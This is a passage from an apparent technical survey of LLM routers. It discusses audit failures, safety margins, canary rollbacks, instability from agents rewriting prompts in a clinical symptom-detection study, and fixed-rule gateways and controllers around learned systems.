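Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems when an operator picks the cheapest router that passes. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often routers chosen this way meet their targets. The routers could decline requests, and each target set a maximum error rate on answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of requests answered (40% or 60%). The selection rule minimised cost, which was not part of the target.

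For each of 19 task families from RouterBench, Hu and colleagues built routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the selected router on the remaining 60%. The cheapest router that passed its audit failed to meet its requirements on the new data in 32.2% of deployments. In 56% of these failures it answered too few requests, in 37% it made too many errors, and in 7% it did both. The failures missed the limit by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

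A router can pass an audit by chance and then fail in deployment. If its true error rate is 31% and the limit is 30%, it will pass an audit of 500 answers about a third of the time. If ten such routers are audited and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. Cheap routers tend to perform close to the limits, since extra quality usually costs money. Choosing one candidate on separate data before auditing it still led to failures in 21.1% of deployments.

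Requiring a margin of safety worked much better.

| Rule for deploying a router | Found a router to deploy | Deployments that broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Passes with 5 points to spare | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Passes with 10 points to spare | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal test, corrected for the number of routers | 78.4% | 0.1% |

MARC-P, one of Hu and colleagues' own methods, requires a five-point margin even at the pessimistic end of an uncertainty estimate. Among routers of similar cost that meet this requirement, it favours those with larger margins. When the aim was the lowest average cost, its choices cost about 2.4 times as much per request as those made by picking the cheapest passing router, although the two rules did not deploy routers in exactly the same cases. A plain ten-point margin did nearly as well as MARC-P, with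 no clear difference in cost where both deployed.

The problem also affected more complex routers. In a second experiment, with routers that learned from the text of each request, the cheapest router that passed the audit failed in 334 of 983 deployments, compared with 31 of 828 for MARC-P. Both experiments randomly split stored benchmark results, so the new data resembled the audit data and no router influenced either. In live use, changing traffic or feedback could well raise the failure rates.

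### Going back to an earlier version

Saved versions let an operator undo an update that passed its tests but made routing worse. Many teams first try a new version on a small part of the traffic (a canary trial) and roll back if the trial goes badly.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits and checks on predictors whose data change over time, not on routers. The system retrains only when it detects a change, has enough labelled outcomes and finds that the current model has become worse. The new model must then pass a two-stage canary trial. If it fails, the system restores the old model and pauses retraining. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the pause lasts until the data are clean or a time limit expires. If the new model was simply poor, a severe decline in performance can end the pause early.

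Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. When the penalty for retraining equalled the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the rollbacks, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. On a stream designed to show the value of rollback, corrupted inputs triggered it, but the system still scored lower than policies that simply retrained.

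One likely drawback of a canary is that most users stay on the old model while a better one is being tested. But this score weights all errors equally, so preventing a rare and dangerous failure counts no more than preventing any other, even though it may be the main reason to have a rollback.

Rollback can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that in simulations with embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot, 79.6% of rollbacks succeeded after conditions changed, and task success recovered only partly. Restoring an old version does not restore the conditions in which it worked. If modules have been learning from a router's traffic, the operator needs to save them along with the router. The operator also needs to remove bad feedback from the training log, or the next retraining could repeat the mistake.

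*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026), a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, gives some evidence for choosing among saved versions of a system instead of correcting it as it goes. A language model looked for three symptoms in patients' notes. Other agents, all running on the same model, analysed its errors and rewrote its instructions up to seven times. The researchers developed the instructions on 200 notes and validated them on 200 others.

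The rewriting often made the system worse. For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID recorded in 3% of notes, the share of cases found swung between 100% and zero. In two of the seven rounds, the system found no cases but was still at least 95% accurate, because nearly all the notes were negative. The table shows F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases found with the share of positive answers that were right.

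| Symptom | First round | Seventh round | With a guiding agent | Best development round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guiding agent told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the development score to 0.47 but left the validation score at zero. A selector agent instead let all seven rounds finish and picked the one with the best development score. It chose the first round for all three symptoms, which avoided the damage from later rewriting but brought no improvement, though the second round would have scored 0.44 on brain fog.

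In the study by Cagan and colleagues, each set of notes had about six cases of brain fog, so a single case changed the share found by about 17 percentage points, making the results for that symptom very noisy. The study did not involve a router, but a router that adjusts itself using a few rare failures could face the same problem, and overall accuracy could hide it in the same way. Their system went back to the previous instructions whenever its score fell, and this did not stop the swings. Automatic rollback based on a noisy score may therefore be a weak safeguard.

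CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) advises letting a chaotic process run and then picking the best outcome. That is reasonable for offline development. In a live router, users would also get results from the bad versions, so the candidate versions would have to run on stored requests or in shadow mode.

### Rules and controllers outside the learned router

Some failures, such as sending harmful requests to whichever model complies, are too serious to rely on a score alone to prevent. A fixed rule can restrict certain requests to approved modules and let the learned router choose only among those.

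*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a software gateway that a company's requests to language models pass through. The gateway keeps its rules outside the models. New controls first run in shadow mode, where they measure real traffic without blocking anything. If the gateway fails to load a new set of rules, it keeps the last good one. It records every change in a log that nobody can overwrite. Fixed rules can block legitimate work, and they cover only the cases somebody foresaw. They also depend on recognising those cases. If a classifier identifies 95% of medical requests, the learned router still decides where the other 5% go.

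*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys a broader version of this design for robots, vehicles, power grids and networks. A language model supervises the system by changing goals, limits or other settings every few seconds or minutes. A fast inner controller, which engineers have shown to be stable without the language model, controls the system directly. If the model fails to respond, the controller keeps its last settings. A safety filter can check each command before it takes effect.

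In a routing system, the inner controller could be a load balancer and the supervisor could set each module's target share. Suppose the load balancer halves any error at each step, while the supervisor's mistakes push a module's share off target by at most two percentage points per step. The total error then can't settle above 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 percentage points. If the mistakes are unbounded, the error is too. Limiting how far the supervisor can change the settings restores the bound, but the system could still settle at a bad target.

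Du and Chan state the general condition in similar terms. The inner loop's errors must stay bounded when disturbances are bounded, a change in settings must change the loop's commands by no more than a proportionate amount, and the language model's mistakes must be bounded at least in probability. They call the result "a design template, not a theorem". The last assumption is the hardest to justify, because a language model can give wrong answers with high confidence and no method yet gives a general bound on its errors.

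What can be guaranteed depends on the language model's role. If the model only helps to design a controller, engineers can verify the finished controller before using it, and the usual proofs apply. If the model supervises the controller, the inner loop can remain stable under the conditions above. If the model issues commands directly, there is little assurance beyond test results and whatever an external filter enforces.

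The same division applies to the safeguards and theorems for routers.

| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Traffic moves by no more than a set amount per update | Software outside the learned router enforces the limit |
| Every module receives some random traffic | The same, and the module is available |
| Restricted requests go only to approved modules | The same, and the system recognises those requests |
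| Error rates stay below a tested limit | Live requests resemble the audit sample, and routing does not change the outcomes |
| Repeated retraining converges | Data respond gradually and weakly enough to each new router, and the training loss has the required shape |
| Loads approach an equilibrium despite delays | Small enough steps, steady arrivals, known delays and cost curves that do not depend on the routing |
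| A slow supervisor leaves the inner loop stable | A stable inner loop and bounded errors from the supervisor |

The first three hold no matter how wrong the learned router is, because they restrict its actions without relying on its estimates. Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed router meets all the assumptions behind any of the other four. Gao and colleagues measured weak feedback in a router, but they used stored answers. For load, Google's DLB comes closest to meeting them because it runs at large scale with small steps, but it fits its cost curves to data that its own routing affects.
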